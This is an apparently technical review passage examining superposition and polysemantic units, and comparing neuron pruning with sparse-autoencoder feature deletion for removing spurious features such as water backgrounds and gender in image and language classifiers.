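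Such an overlap would make pruning, like projection, do more damage to the bird feature. Let s and c again be the background and bird directions, and suppose we prune every unit that carries any of s. All of the overlap s·c comes from those units, so they must contain at least a fraction (s·c)² of the bird direction's squared length. With an overlap of 1/2, pruning them removes at least a quarter of the bird feature, and may remove much more. The Beatles result suggests a further problem. If the network recognises a waterbird partly by the water, removing the water feature weakens its recognition of the bird even where the bird's own direction is left intact.

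Retraining a network on the same data from a different random start may not remove overlaps between features that come from the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the overlaps between class directions across ten training runs in small networks with known classes. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the pattern of overlaps was only weakly similar from run to run, with a correlation of 0.17 to 0.18. This run-to-run correlation rose to between 0.80 and 0.92 when the correlation structure spanned all the classes, but only to between 0.25 and 0.47 when classes were correlated just in pairs.

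### Sharing units when there is room for everything

Units can be polysemantic even when a layer has a dimension for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to incidental causes such as regularisation and noise during training. A preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains one mechanism in a network with n features and m ≥ n units.

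Training includes a penalty on the absolute size of activations, which pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with equal strength. Reducing the error pushes each weight up in proportion to its current size. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink to zero, until each feature is represented by a single unit, usually the one that happened to match it best at the start.

Two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same best unit. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the false readings and nothing pushes the features apart. Half of all collisions are of this harmless kind, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared units is about

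n²/(4m).

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared units in a layer of 256 units and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across that range agreed well with the formula. Widening the layer therefore reduces sharing slowly, and the expected number of shared units falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 units.

However, the training inputs contained only one feature at a time. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that the result is sensitive to this assumption, but that the assumption is fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely co-occur. Water and waterbirds do co-occur, and if they shared a unit with opposite signs, they would cancel in most waterbird images. This mechanism is therefore more likely to pair water with something seldom photographed near it.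 Pruning the unit would then also damage that other feature, which nobody would have thought to check.

The remedy for shared units depends on why features share them. If the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the units, a rotation is enough to separate them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case as one of three ways units can be polysemantic without superposition.

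Rotating the axes does not separate the colliding features just described, because they point in exactly opposite directions and stay opposite under any rotation. But the layer has spare dimensions, and further training could move one of the features into one of them. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying the shared unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. The paper does not report a test of this.

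If a layer has more features than dimensions, rotation does not remove the overlap either, and retraining can remove all of it only if the network drops features. A wider layer could fit all the features, but would change the network's architecture. Training can still control which features overlap, for instance by keeping the background feature from overlapping with the bird feature.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. The success of a sparse autoencoder therefore does not prove that a layer's features are in superposition.

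### From toy networks to classifiers

Most of these networks were trained to reconstruct every feature they received. A bird classifier only has to produce a label, so it can discard or merge anything that does not help. It might ignore thousands of background details, which would leave more room for the features it uses. It might also fail to separate bird from water, because doing so rarely improves its accuracy on the training data. The toy experiments do not show which effect is larger.

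Predictions from these small networks also depend on how often a feature occurs and how much it matters to the loss, which determine whether it gets its own unit. Nobody has measured either quantity well in large networks, and Elhage and colleagues list estimating both as an open problem. Redwood Research found that changing the activation function made the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping features quite different. The neat ten-feature code was also the best of 1,000 attempts, whereas people usually train a large classifier once or a few times.

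Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to show superposition and a mixture of clean and polysemantic units, but they are much less sure that the geometric shapes will appear there. Their account fits an observation from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the proportion of polysemantic units rises with depth. Deeper layers respond to more specific features, such as a floppy ear instead of an edge, and these are rarer. Their rarity would explain the trend, but so might other differences between early and late layers.

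## Measurements of spurious features in trained image models

Researchers can score each unit in a trained image network by what it responds to, even without knowing all the network's features. They can then test whether the scores help remove a spurious feature.

### Scoring units by where they look

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues studied spurious features in Waterbirds using three networks already trained on large image collections: ResNet-50, RegNetY (another convolutional network) and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its final activation vector, using the usual Waterbirds training images.

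To score the units, they used a segmentation program to mark the bird's pixels in each image. They then used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to estimate how strongly each pixel influenced each unit, ignoring the sign of the influence. A unit's score is the average influence of a bird pixel minus that of a background pixel, averaged over the training images. They kept only the highest-scoring units and trained a new linear classifier on them.

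| Worst-group accuracy | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Best-scoring units | 67.7% (100 units) | 88.0% (350) | 79.8% (100), 88.6% (700) |
| Best-scoring coordinates after a random rotation | 55.8% (300) | 85.6% (350) | 76.6% (100), 89.2% (700) |
| Core part of a supervised autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Upper bound | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

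The upper bound comes from training the same kind of classifier on part of the balanced test set and testing it on the rest. The bound applies only to this training method. Darbinyan and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent with early stopping can find linear classifiers that do better on the worst group.

In ResNet-50, selecting units closed about a third of the gap between 60.2% and the bound, and raised accuracy over the whole test set from 83.1% to 88.0%. The best 100 units are about 5% of the layer's 2,048, and the improvement lasted only while the classifier used no more than about 260. Discarding the 1,788 units least focused on the bird therefore helped, but discarding only the worst few hundred did not. If the background had been encoded in only a few dozen units, removing just those should have been enough.

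### The rotation test

A classifier with 100 inputs may do better than one with 2,048 simply because it has less room to overfit. A rotation test by Darbinyan and colleagues helps rule this out. They multiplied every activation vector by a random rotation matrix, scored the new coordinates in the same way and again kept the highest-scoring ones.

A rotation loses no information, so a linear classifier that uses every coordinate can make the same predictions, but each new coordinate mixes all the old units. In 2,048 dimensions, a randomly oriented feature direction is effectively spread across about 683 units, a third of the layer. If the bird and background directions had no special relation to the original axes, selecting coordinates should work equally well before and after the rotation.

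The rotated version worked much worse in ResNet-50. The best 300 rotated coordinates scored 55.8%, below the 60.2% for the whole layer. The 67.7% result used fewer coordinates, but rotated coordinates also scored lower than the same number of units, for any number up to 250. The units therefore separate bird from background better than arbitrary directions do. They align only partly with that distinction, because even the best selection of units scored 15 points below the bound.

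Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the test in *Network Dissection* to find out whether single units have any meaning. They compared the image regions where a unit was most active with regions that people had outlined as objects, parts, textures and other concepts. If the overlap was large enough, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, a random rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The network could still classify equally well after a rotation, because the next layer can undo it. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a network's units are interpretable.

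Because a rotation leaves the overlaps between feature directions unchanged, the test measures alignment and is blind to superposition.

### A better basis than the units

Darbinyan and colleagues also looked for a linear transformation that would separate bird from background better than the units do. Their autoencoder splits the activation vector into three parts. The first is trained to predict the bird, the second to predict the background, and the third carries whatever else is needed to rebuild the original vector. A penalty discourages dependence between the bird and background parts. While training the autoencoder, they repeated images from the small groups until all four groups were equally common.

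On ResNet-50, a classifier that used only the bird part scored 78.7%, which closes about four fifths of the gap. This is 11 points better than selecting units, but the comparison is not quite fair because the autoencoder learned from balanced groups and the background label of every training image, whereas the unit scores used only the outlines of the birds. The encoding also seems to have accidentally lost some information. A classifier trained on all three parts together beat one trained on the original vector by about six points, but the two would have scored the same if the encoding were perfect.

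RegNetY's units were also aligned with the distinction between bird and background. Its best 350 units scored 88.0%, about the same as the 87.4% for the bird part of the autoencoder. The rotation gives weaker evidence here, because rotated coordinates did clearly worse than units only when the classifier used about 150 inputs or fewer. Even after rotation, 350 coordinates beat the full layer, so some of RegNetY's gain may come from having fewer inputs.

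No such effect appeared in DINOv2. Keeping its best 100 units cut worst-group accuracy by almost nine points, and keeping 700 (about nine tenths of the layer) made no difference. The scores also varied less from unit to unit than in ResNet-50. The autoencoder's bird part still reached 93.5%, close to the bound of 94.6%. Bird and background are therefore nearly separable in DINOv2, but along directions that don't align with individual units. This resembles the two-unit layer in which both units were polysemantic but a rotation separated the features.

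The architecture may explain the difference. The final activations of both convolutional networks come directly from a ReLU followed by an average over positions, which privileges their axes, while DINOv2's come from a transformer's residual stream. But DINOv2 also learned without labels, and three networks are too few to separate the two explanations.

Even where units are aligned, a list of units to prune applies only to the network it came from. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the units of image classifiers trained from different random starts match better before one of the networks is rotated than after. This is one reason to expect some agreement between networks, but the agreement is limited. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) compares matched units in pairs of networks and finds that, except at the narrowest widths, they correlate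 less in two trained networks than in two untrained ones.

### A network trained on the shortcut

None of Darbinyan and colleagues' networks had learned its features from Waterbirds, so their training did not specifically reward linking water with waterbirds. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured units in a network that had learned from a spurious correlation. Their Dominoes images join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. The object in the photograph determines the label, but the digit also predicts it during training.

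For each of 512 channels, they replaced the object with one from another image and measured how much the channel changed, then did the same for the digit. The core effect percentage is the object's share of the two changes:

core effect percentage = 100% × object effect / (object effect + digit effect),

averaged over images. A channel that responds only to the object scores 100%. In a network trained without the correlation, the channels scored close to 100%. With the correlation they scored around 50%, so pruning a typical channel would remove the effects of digit and object together.

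Individual positions within a channel looked quite different, often scoring close to 0% or 100%. The same channel responds to the digit where the digit is and to the object where the object is. Before classifying, the network averages each channel over all positions, which merges the two responses.

A score of 50% does not prove that a channel is polysemantic. A channel that detects only curved edges would respond to both the loop of a 6 and the wheel of a car. This makes little difference for pruning, since removing the channel removes both signals. Separating features by position is also easier in Dominoes than elsewhere because the digit and object never overlap, whereas no region of a photograph shows only a person's gender. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) found the spurious feature more separable in Waterbirds than in CelebA in two-dimensional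 plots of activations, but such plots are weak evidence because they distort distances.

### What a unit's label says about its use

People who want to prune a spurious feature often start from descriptions of what each unit detects. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) automates these descriptions. One model captions the images that activate a unit most, and a language model condenses the captions into a few candidate labels. An image generator then produces pictures for each candidate, and the method usually picks the label whose pictures best activate the unit.

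Researchers pruned units by label in a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten types of land cover. In the network's fourth and last block, 41.65% of the units had labels related to fishing. Pruning them left overall accuracy at 95.26%, and accuracy in every class was identical to two decimal places. Pruning the 29.74% labelled "pink" or "purple" cut overall accuracy to 24.33%. Accuracy fell to 0% in six classes, including forest, pasture and residential areas, but only from 92.8% to 76% for rivers and from 95% to 88.3% for annual crops.

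The fishing result shows that a unit's label can be weak evidence of how the classifier uses the unit. A unit affects the prediction only if its activation varies across the images being classified and later layers give it weight. Bai and colleagues chose the most activating images from a pool that combined EuroSAT with two collections of everyday photographs, so a unit could get its label from photographs unlike those in the classifier's task. Some of these units may even be inactive on every image. Their image rankings would then be arbitrary, and many could end up with the same images and label.

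The pink and purple result does not establish a spurious correlation between these colours and the six classes, which is how Bai and colleagues interpret it. Accuracy would also collapse if the units carried core features along with colour, or features that nobody had labelled. The EuroSAT results also don't include a control that removes a random group of units of the same size. Bai and colleagues did run a random control on a smaller land-cover network, where removing a random half of the units in one layer, without retraining the classifier, cut accuracy from 71.6% to 49.5%. Removing nearly a third of a layer can evidently do great damage regardless of how the units are labelled.

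The six scores of exactly 0% suggest a further problem. The pruned network had almost stopped predicting those classes, possibly because pruning shifted its outputs in the same way on all images. Zero ablation can cause such a shift because it removes each pruned unit's average contribution, which mean ablation would have preserved.

Labels also describe only a unit's strongest activations, so a shared unit can look like a detector of only its main feature, as in the toy networks. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores weaker activations and tends to give polysemantic units a vague label such as "patterned items".

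### Do vision encoders use superposition?

The poor alignment in DINOv2 could come from rotation, superposition or both. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for superposition in vision encoders, the networks that turn images into activation vectors for other systems to use. Most show that units are hard to interpret, which does not establish superposition.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, showed 500 images of simple coloured shapes to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They found units that responded to more than one shape or colour, such as one that preferred both circles and squares. They took this as proof of superposition, but it is only evidence of polysemantic units. Pairs of features that shared more units were easier to confuse in CLIP's output, but the correlation was weak and they did not intervene on any unit.

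*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP's units with the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders. It scores each unit or feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, and people in a user study agreed with the score's ranking 79% of the time. The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best dictionary feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had units. In the last layer, about 90% of the features in a dictionary of that size scored higher than the original units.

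The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the "units" were coordinates of the residual stream, and there was little reason to expect those to be interpretable. The score also rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. A coordinate that varies around zero then has a middling value on most images, so nearly every pair of images counts towards its score, however similar its top images are. A dictionary of the same width already did far better, so much of the gain may come from a better choice of axes rather than from separating out extra features.

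Two other comparisons favour dictionary features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found dictionary features substantially more interpretable than vision units in a small automated rating of 100 of each. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, dictionary features captured broad categories more often than baseline features or random projections. But scores like these need a strong control, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points come close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

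In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) predicted one encoder's activations from another's by linear regression, whose accuracy does not change when the activations are rotated. For most pairs of DINO and CLIP models and layers, dictionary features gave better predictions than raw activations. They call this "consistent with superposition". The result supports little more than that, because their dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had dimensions, which gave the regression more predictors, and they trained it partly to reconstruct the other model's activations.

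A direct count of features would settle more. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate one from the share p_i of a sparse autoencoder's total activation that goes to each dictionary feature:

effective features = exp(−sum of p_i log p_i).

If k features share the activation equally, the effective number of features is k. Dividing this count by the number of units gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than units. In toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights. But the count changes with the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons, not as an absolute number. For their image classifiers, including a ResNet-18, they report how training against adversarial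 examples changed the count, but these changes don't show whether a layer held more features than channels.

Polysemanticity can increase while superposition decreases. Earlier work found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes units more polysemantic. In small networks trained on a logical task, however, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half.

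### What only a removal experiment can show

Finding out how much better a direction would be than a set of units for removing a spurious feature requires testing both, not just measuring what units respond to. A fair comparison would remove the same feature from the same layer both ways, using the same labelled images to choose the units and the direction. Both removals would be adjusted to leave equally little of the background. The test would then be how well the untouched later layers recognised birds on images where background and label were independent. Pruning an equal number of random units would show how much damage pruning itself causes.

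Darbinyan and colleagues compared units with a learned basis in the same layer, but they gave the two methods different information and retrained the classifier each time. Bai and colleagues kept their EuroSAT classifier fixed but removed only units. Later work on CLIP removed the same feature in two ways, by removing units and by removing dictionary features.

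## Experiments that remove the same feature by units and by dictionary features

Two experiments compared pruning units with deleting dictionary features as ways to remove a spurious feature from the same network. One used language models that classify biographies, with gender as the spurious feature. The other used CLIP, with hair colour and photographic backgrounds. Deleting dictionary features worked better in both, but how much this counts against pruning units depends on which units the researchers pruned, how many, and how they chose them.

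### Gender in the biographies of nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues built their classifiers from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion. They averaged the residual-stream activations of one late layer over each biography and trained linear classifiers on these averages. They trained the classifiers only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tested them on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

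Their removal method, SHIFT, starts by finding the dictionary features that matter to the classifier. Let m be the loss, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession. For a feature with activation a, the effect of removal is

effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(with a unchanged).

Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so they estimate it from gradients:

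effect ≈ −a × (average of ∂m/∂a at ten values between 0 and a).

They add up each feature's effects over all positions in a text, average the totals over biographies and keep the features with the largest effects. This leaves 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.

A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues rejected one feature that responded to female words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In total, they rejected 55 features in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, and set them to zero. An optional last step retrains the linear classifier, but the results below are for the original classifier.

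They meant to repeat the procedure with neurons but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons detected. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. Human raters scored the 30 most influential dictionary features at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the 30 most influential neurons at 36.0.

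Instead, they tested neurons with a "skyline", a comparison condition that uses information SHIFT does not have, in this case the gender labels of the balanced data. They used these labels to find the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, then removed the top 55 in Pythia and the top 43 in Gemma. They also ran a feature skyline, using the same procedure on dictionary features.

| Accuracy on balanced data (%) | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
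|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Features chosen by a person removed (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Top neurons removed (neuron skyline) | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Top features removed (feature skyline) | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
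| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The gender columns show how often the output matches gender, so the ideal is 50%. Removing dictionary features brought both models close to 50%, while removing neurons helped Pythia somewhat and did not help Gemma.

### Reading the groups out of the averages

The four test groups are equal in size, so the profession accuracy P and the gender match G also determine how well the classifier does when gender points to the right profession and when it points to the wrong one. For male professors and female nurses, a correct answer always matches gender. For female professors and male nurses, it never does. It follows that

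accuracy where gender agrees = P + G − 50%

accuracy where gender conflicts = P − G + 50%.

| Profession accuracy (%) | Pythia: agrees | Pythia: conflicts | Gemma: agrees | Gemma: conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Neuron skyline | 98.7 | 52.3 | 99.4 | 30.8 |
| Feature skyline | 92.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

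In Pythia, removing neurons improved results on the conflicting groups a little under half as much as removing features did. In Gemma, removing neurons made results on those groups slightly worse.

The fall in Gemma's worst-group accuracy, from 18.2% to 5.6%, overstates the harm from pruning neurons. The average over the two conflicting groups fell by only five points, so accuracy in the better group must have risen slightly, from 53.4% to 56.0%. The gender match rose by only 2.4 points. Pruning seems mostly to have shifted the classifier's predictions towards one profession, with little change in its reliance on gender.

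Removing features had a similar side effect. With the feature skyline, Gemma scored 56.7% on one conflicting group and, by the same arithmetic, 97.5% on the other. With SHIFT, it scored 50% and 99%. A classifier that still used gender heavily would do badly on both groups, so the classifier had probably stopped relying on gender but now predicted one profession too often.

The published figures for the Pythia feature skyline seem inconsistent, because if the two conflicting groups average 84.2% and one is at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. Either the test set was not exactly balanced or one of the figures is slightly wrong. An error of a few points would not change the comparison with the neurons' 52.3%.

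### Do the same neurons serve both tasks?

Marks and colleagues attribute the poor result to the fact that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting the profession. This overlap could explain the Gemma result if the classifier's score is modeled as the sum of a gender term and a profession term. In the conflicting groups, the terms have opposite signs, and the classifier is right only when the profession term is larger in magnitude. Pruning neurons that carry both signals in the same proportion shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the larger term stays larger and the predictions do not change.

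But the predictions would also stay the same if the pruned neurons carried very little of either signal, and the accuracies do not distinguish these explanations. In Pythia, pruning did reduce how often the output matched gender, and it did not obviously damage the profession signal, since profession accuracy rose by almost 14 points. The clearest failure there is that the output still matched gender 73% of the time after pruning.

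An experiment that pruned only neurons gives better evidence that features share neurons. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) separates gender stereotypes from facts about gender. A model that completes "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on a stereotype, while one that does so after "The woman is nice, isn't" relies on the meaning of "woman". Pruning the neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B made the models much worse at factual ones. This damage did not show up on some bias benchmarks, because a model that has lost its knowledge of gender can look less biased.

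Veloso and Schütze study neurons inside the feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs), where a nonlinearity makes the axes meaningful, so an arbitrary choice of axes can't explain the sharing they find. The sharing still may not be polysemanticity in the usual sense, because a model could represent gender once and use it for both kinds of answer. In that case, removing the dictionary feature for gender would do the same damage. Gender and profession are less closely related, so a single feature is less likely to serve both.

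### Equal numbers are not equal shares

The skylines removed equal numbers of neurons and features. But if gender lay along a random direction in one of Pythia's 512-dimensional activation spaces, the 55 largest coordinates of that direction would carry a little under half of its squared length, while a single dictionary feature pointing in that direction would carry all of it.

In the appendix, Marks and colleagues draw their neurons from three places in every layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Pythia has roughly 8,000 of these coordinates up to the layer that the classifier reads, so pruning 55 neurons removes about 0.7% of them. Gemma has roughly 150,000, so pruning 43 neurons removes about 0.03%. It would be surprising if so few coordinates held most of the gender signal.

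Results from another task in the same paper suggest how large the neurons' disadvantage is. Marks and colleagues measured how many features or neurons the models need to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". About 100 features were enough to account for most of Pythia's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. The feature counts understate what the circuits use, because the circuits also include the autoencoders' error terms, each of which is a whole vector. In the removal tests, where the error terms stayed in place, deleting a few features was enough to destroy the models' performance, while doing the same with neurons meant deleting hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

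Removing equal numbers of neurons and features makes sense if the question is how much a person can do by inspecting 55 of them. To find out whether pruning can remove gender without losing the profession, it would be better to keep pruning neurons until the gender match fell to about 54%, as it did with features, and then compare profession accuracy. Pruning neurons might then work as well as removing features, or pruning thousands of them might destroy the profession signal before the gender match fell that far.

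The ranking also made neuron pruning perform worse than it could have. It used only each neuron's contribution to gender and ignored the profession labels in the balanced data. As in the four-unit example, ranking units by the spurious feature alone may not find the best ones to prune. Neither skyline condition is an upper limit, despite the name. In Pythia, the features that a person chose gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 62.9% for the feature skyline.

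Marks and colleagues take the similar results of SHIFT and the feature skyline as a sign that people choose close to the best features. But the person and the skyline had little room to choose differently. Each picked 43 of the 46 features in Gemma's circuit, so at least 40 of their choices had to be the same. In Pythia, at least 43 of the 55 chosen features had to be the same.

### Averages, zeros and the choice of axes

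The two skylines also replace the removed activations with different values, setting neurons to their averages and features to zero. If this difference affected the results, it probably favored the neuron skyline. A dictionary feature is zero on most inputs, but a coordinate of the residual stream can have an average far from zero, and setting it to zero would then disturb the network on every input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that zeroing many neurons can produce activations unlike any the network normally receives.

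Setting the features to zero may have been a worse choice than setting them to their averages. Zeroing a gender feature also removes its average contribution, which could be why the Gemma classifier began to favour one profession. Using the averages instead would have tested this.

In Gemma, the comparison also favoured dictionary features in another way. Some features respond mainly to the marker that opens every text. They can have large effects on the output, but nobody can interpret them, so Marks and colleagues excluded them from both SHIFT and the feature skyline. They describe no such filter for neurons. If some neurons behave the same way, they could have taken up places among the 43 neurons.

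The most serious problem is the choice of units. The neurons came from three places, none of which directly follows a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. The output of a feed-forward block, for example, is a linear mixture of the hidden neurons inside it. Arora and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for using these outputs instead of the hidden activations, and argue that better-chosen neurons can match dictionary features on the verb task.

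The experiment shows that pruning a few coordinates from mostly arbitrary sets of axes is a poor way to remove gender. Rotating the features away from those axes would be enough to cause this result, even in a model with a dimension for every feature. The experiment is weak evidence about both superposition and the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks.

The dictionaries also had extra information from training, which for Pythia used about two billion tokens of text. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since the text had no labels and anyone can reuse the dictionaries for other tasks. But part of their advantage comes from a long search for better directions, which had no equivalent for the neurons.

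### How hard was the task?

Much of what SHIFT removed from Pythia was information about individual words. *Sparse Feature Circuits* includes a dictionary for Pythia's embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token before the model combines information across tokens. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, a later re-analysis, reports that ten of the 55 rejected features came from this layer. Removing only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

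Deleting the gendered words from the biographies worked at least as well. A classifier trained on the edited texts, using an early layer of Pythia, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on its worst group. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, overall accuracy was 86.5%. Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, while SHIFT can reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspected. But the task does not show that dictionary features can remove anything more abstract than a list of words.

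A dictionary can easily learn a direction for "she" because the word has the same embedding wherever it appears. That embedding is spread over all 512 coordinates, and every other word uses the same coordinates, so pruning them is a particularly bad way to delete one word. Dictionary features might have a smaller advantage over neurons for a feature that the model computes in its later layers.

The results on Gemma are some evidence that SHIFT does more than this. Marks and colleagues used no dictionary for Gemma's embeddings, and removing features still lowered the gender match to 51.5%. But features in early layers may behave much like word detectors.

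### Hair colour and backgrounds in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared features and neurons on CelebA and Waterbirds in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They reversed the usual CelebA task, so that the classifier identified gender and the spurious feature was hair colour. CLIP can classify an image without training on the task, by choosing the short description, such as "a photo of a landbird", that is closest to the image. Its reliance on a background therefore comes from its original training on images and captions, not from the 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set.

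They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's activations, each with 49,152 features for a vector of 768 coordinates. To choose what to remove from a layer, they split the training images into those with the spurious attribute and those without it, and selected every feature j for which

average activation on images with it > average activation on images without it + τ.

Lowering the threshold τ selects more features. For each layer, they tried values from 0.000001 to 1, set the selected features to zero and measured accuracy on validation images. Under a strict criterion, they chose the threshold that did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed criterion, they prioritized the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. They then repeated the procedure with the 768 coordinates of the residual stream in place of the features.

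This design avoids the problem of comparing equal numbers of units and dictionary features, because the amount removed is chosen separately for each method using the validation images. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy each method reached on the test images in any layer.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Nothing removed | Random features | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
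| CelebA, strict | 77.78 | 77.78 | 78.89 | 81.11 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78 | 78.89 | 80.56 | 86.67 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43 | 22.43 | 22.43 | 24.61 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43 | 22.59 | 22.43 | 36.60 |

The differences in the strict CelebA result are small. All the worst-group percentages are multiples of 1/180, which suggests a group of 180 images. In that case, CLIP classified 140 of them correctly before any removal, 142 after the best removal of neurons and 146 after the best removal of features. Removing features therefore gained six images, four more than removing neurons.

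Features also had more chances to produce a high score. Joseph and colleagues tested five kinds of dictionary on CelebA, which gave 58 combinations of dictionary and layer, compared with only 12 layers of neurons. The best of 58 noisy results will usually be higher than the best of 12, even if the methods are equally good. The difference is harder to dismiss under the relaxed criterion, because features raised the number of correct images to 156 and neurons raised it to 145.

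Their summary table makes the features look slightly better still, because it combines results from different dictionaries. For layer 2 on Waterbirds, it lists accuracies of 71.95% overall and 24.61% on the worst group. The dictionary that reached 71.95% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%, and the one that reached 24.61% on the worst group left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.99%.

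### Why the neurons did nothing on Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, the relaxed criterion produced a larger gain. The best removal of features raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from about 22% to 37%, which fits an increase from 144 to 235 correct classifications in a group of 642 images. With one type of dictionary, worst-group accuracy rose in nine of the 12 layers. Across all three types, it rose in 16 of the 36 combinations of layer and dictionary type and fell in six. Even after the best removal, CLIP misclassified almost two thirds of the group, which is worse than guessing at random between the two kinds of bird.

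Pruning neurons left overall and worst-group accuracy identical to the original, to two decimal places, in all 12 layers and under both criteria. This is also strange, because removing coordinates that respond to water should change at least a few predictions. The most likely explanation is that the search chose thresholds so high that it removed few neurons or none, because removing more hurt performance on the validation images. If so, the search found no neurons worth pruning, and the result doesn't show that pruning the neurons for water has no effect.

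The procedure was also poorly suited to coordinates of the residual stream. A dictionary feature is never negative, so one that detects water has a higher average on images with water. A coordinate can respond to water by becoming more negative, and the rule would never select such a coordinate. The procedure set the coordinates it did select to zero instead of their averages, which risked disturbing every image. Checking for changes in both directions and using mean ablation would have been a fairer test of the coordinates.

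Even when applied to dictionary features, the rule does not isolate the background. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, so the rule can also select features that detect waterbirds, much as a difference of averages mixes the bird and background directions. Choosing the threshold on validation images limits the damage but does not separate the two kinds of feature.

It is also unclear why the removal helped. Joseph and colleagues define the spurious attribute as a water background, so the rule should select features for water. But the group CLIP classifies least accurately is probably waterbirds on land, where those features should be mostly inactive. The paper's illustrations show features for land as well as water, so both may have been removed. Without accuracy figures for all four groups, it is hard to tell whether CLIP became less sensitive to the background or just more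 likely to answer "waterbird".

It is also unclear whether the features and neurons came from the same part of the model. The paper describes the dictionaries as trained on the residual stream, but an appendix lists one type, in the first six layers, as trained on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. The best Waterbirds result came from a dictionary of that type in one of those layers.

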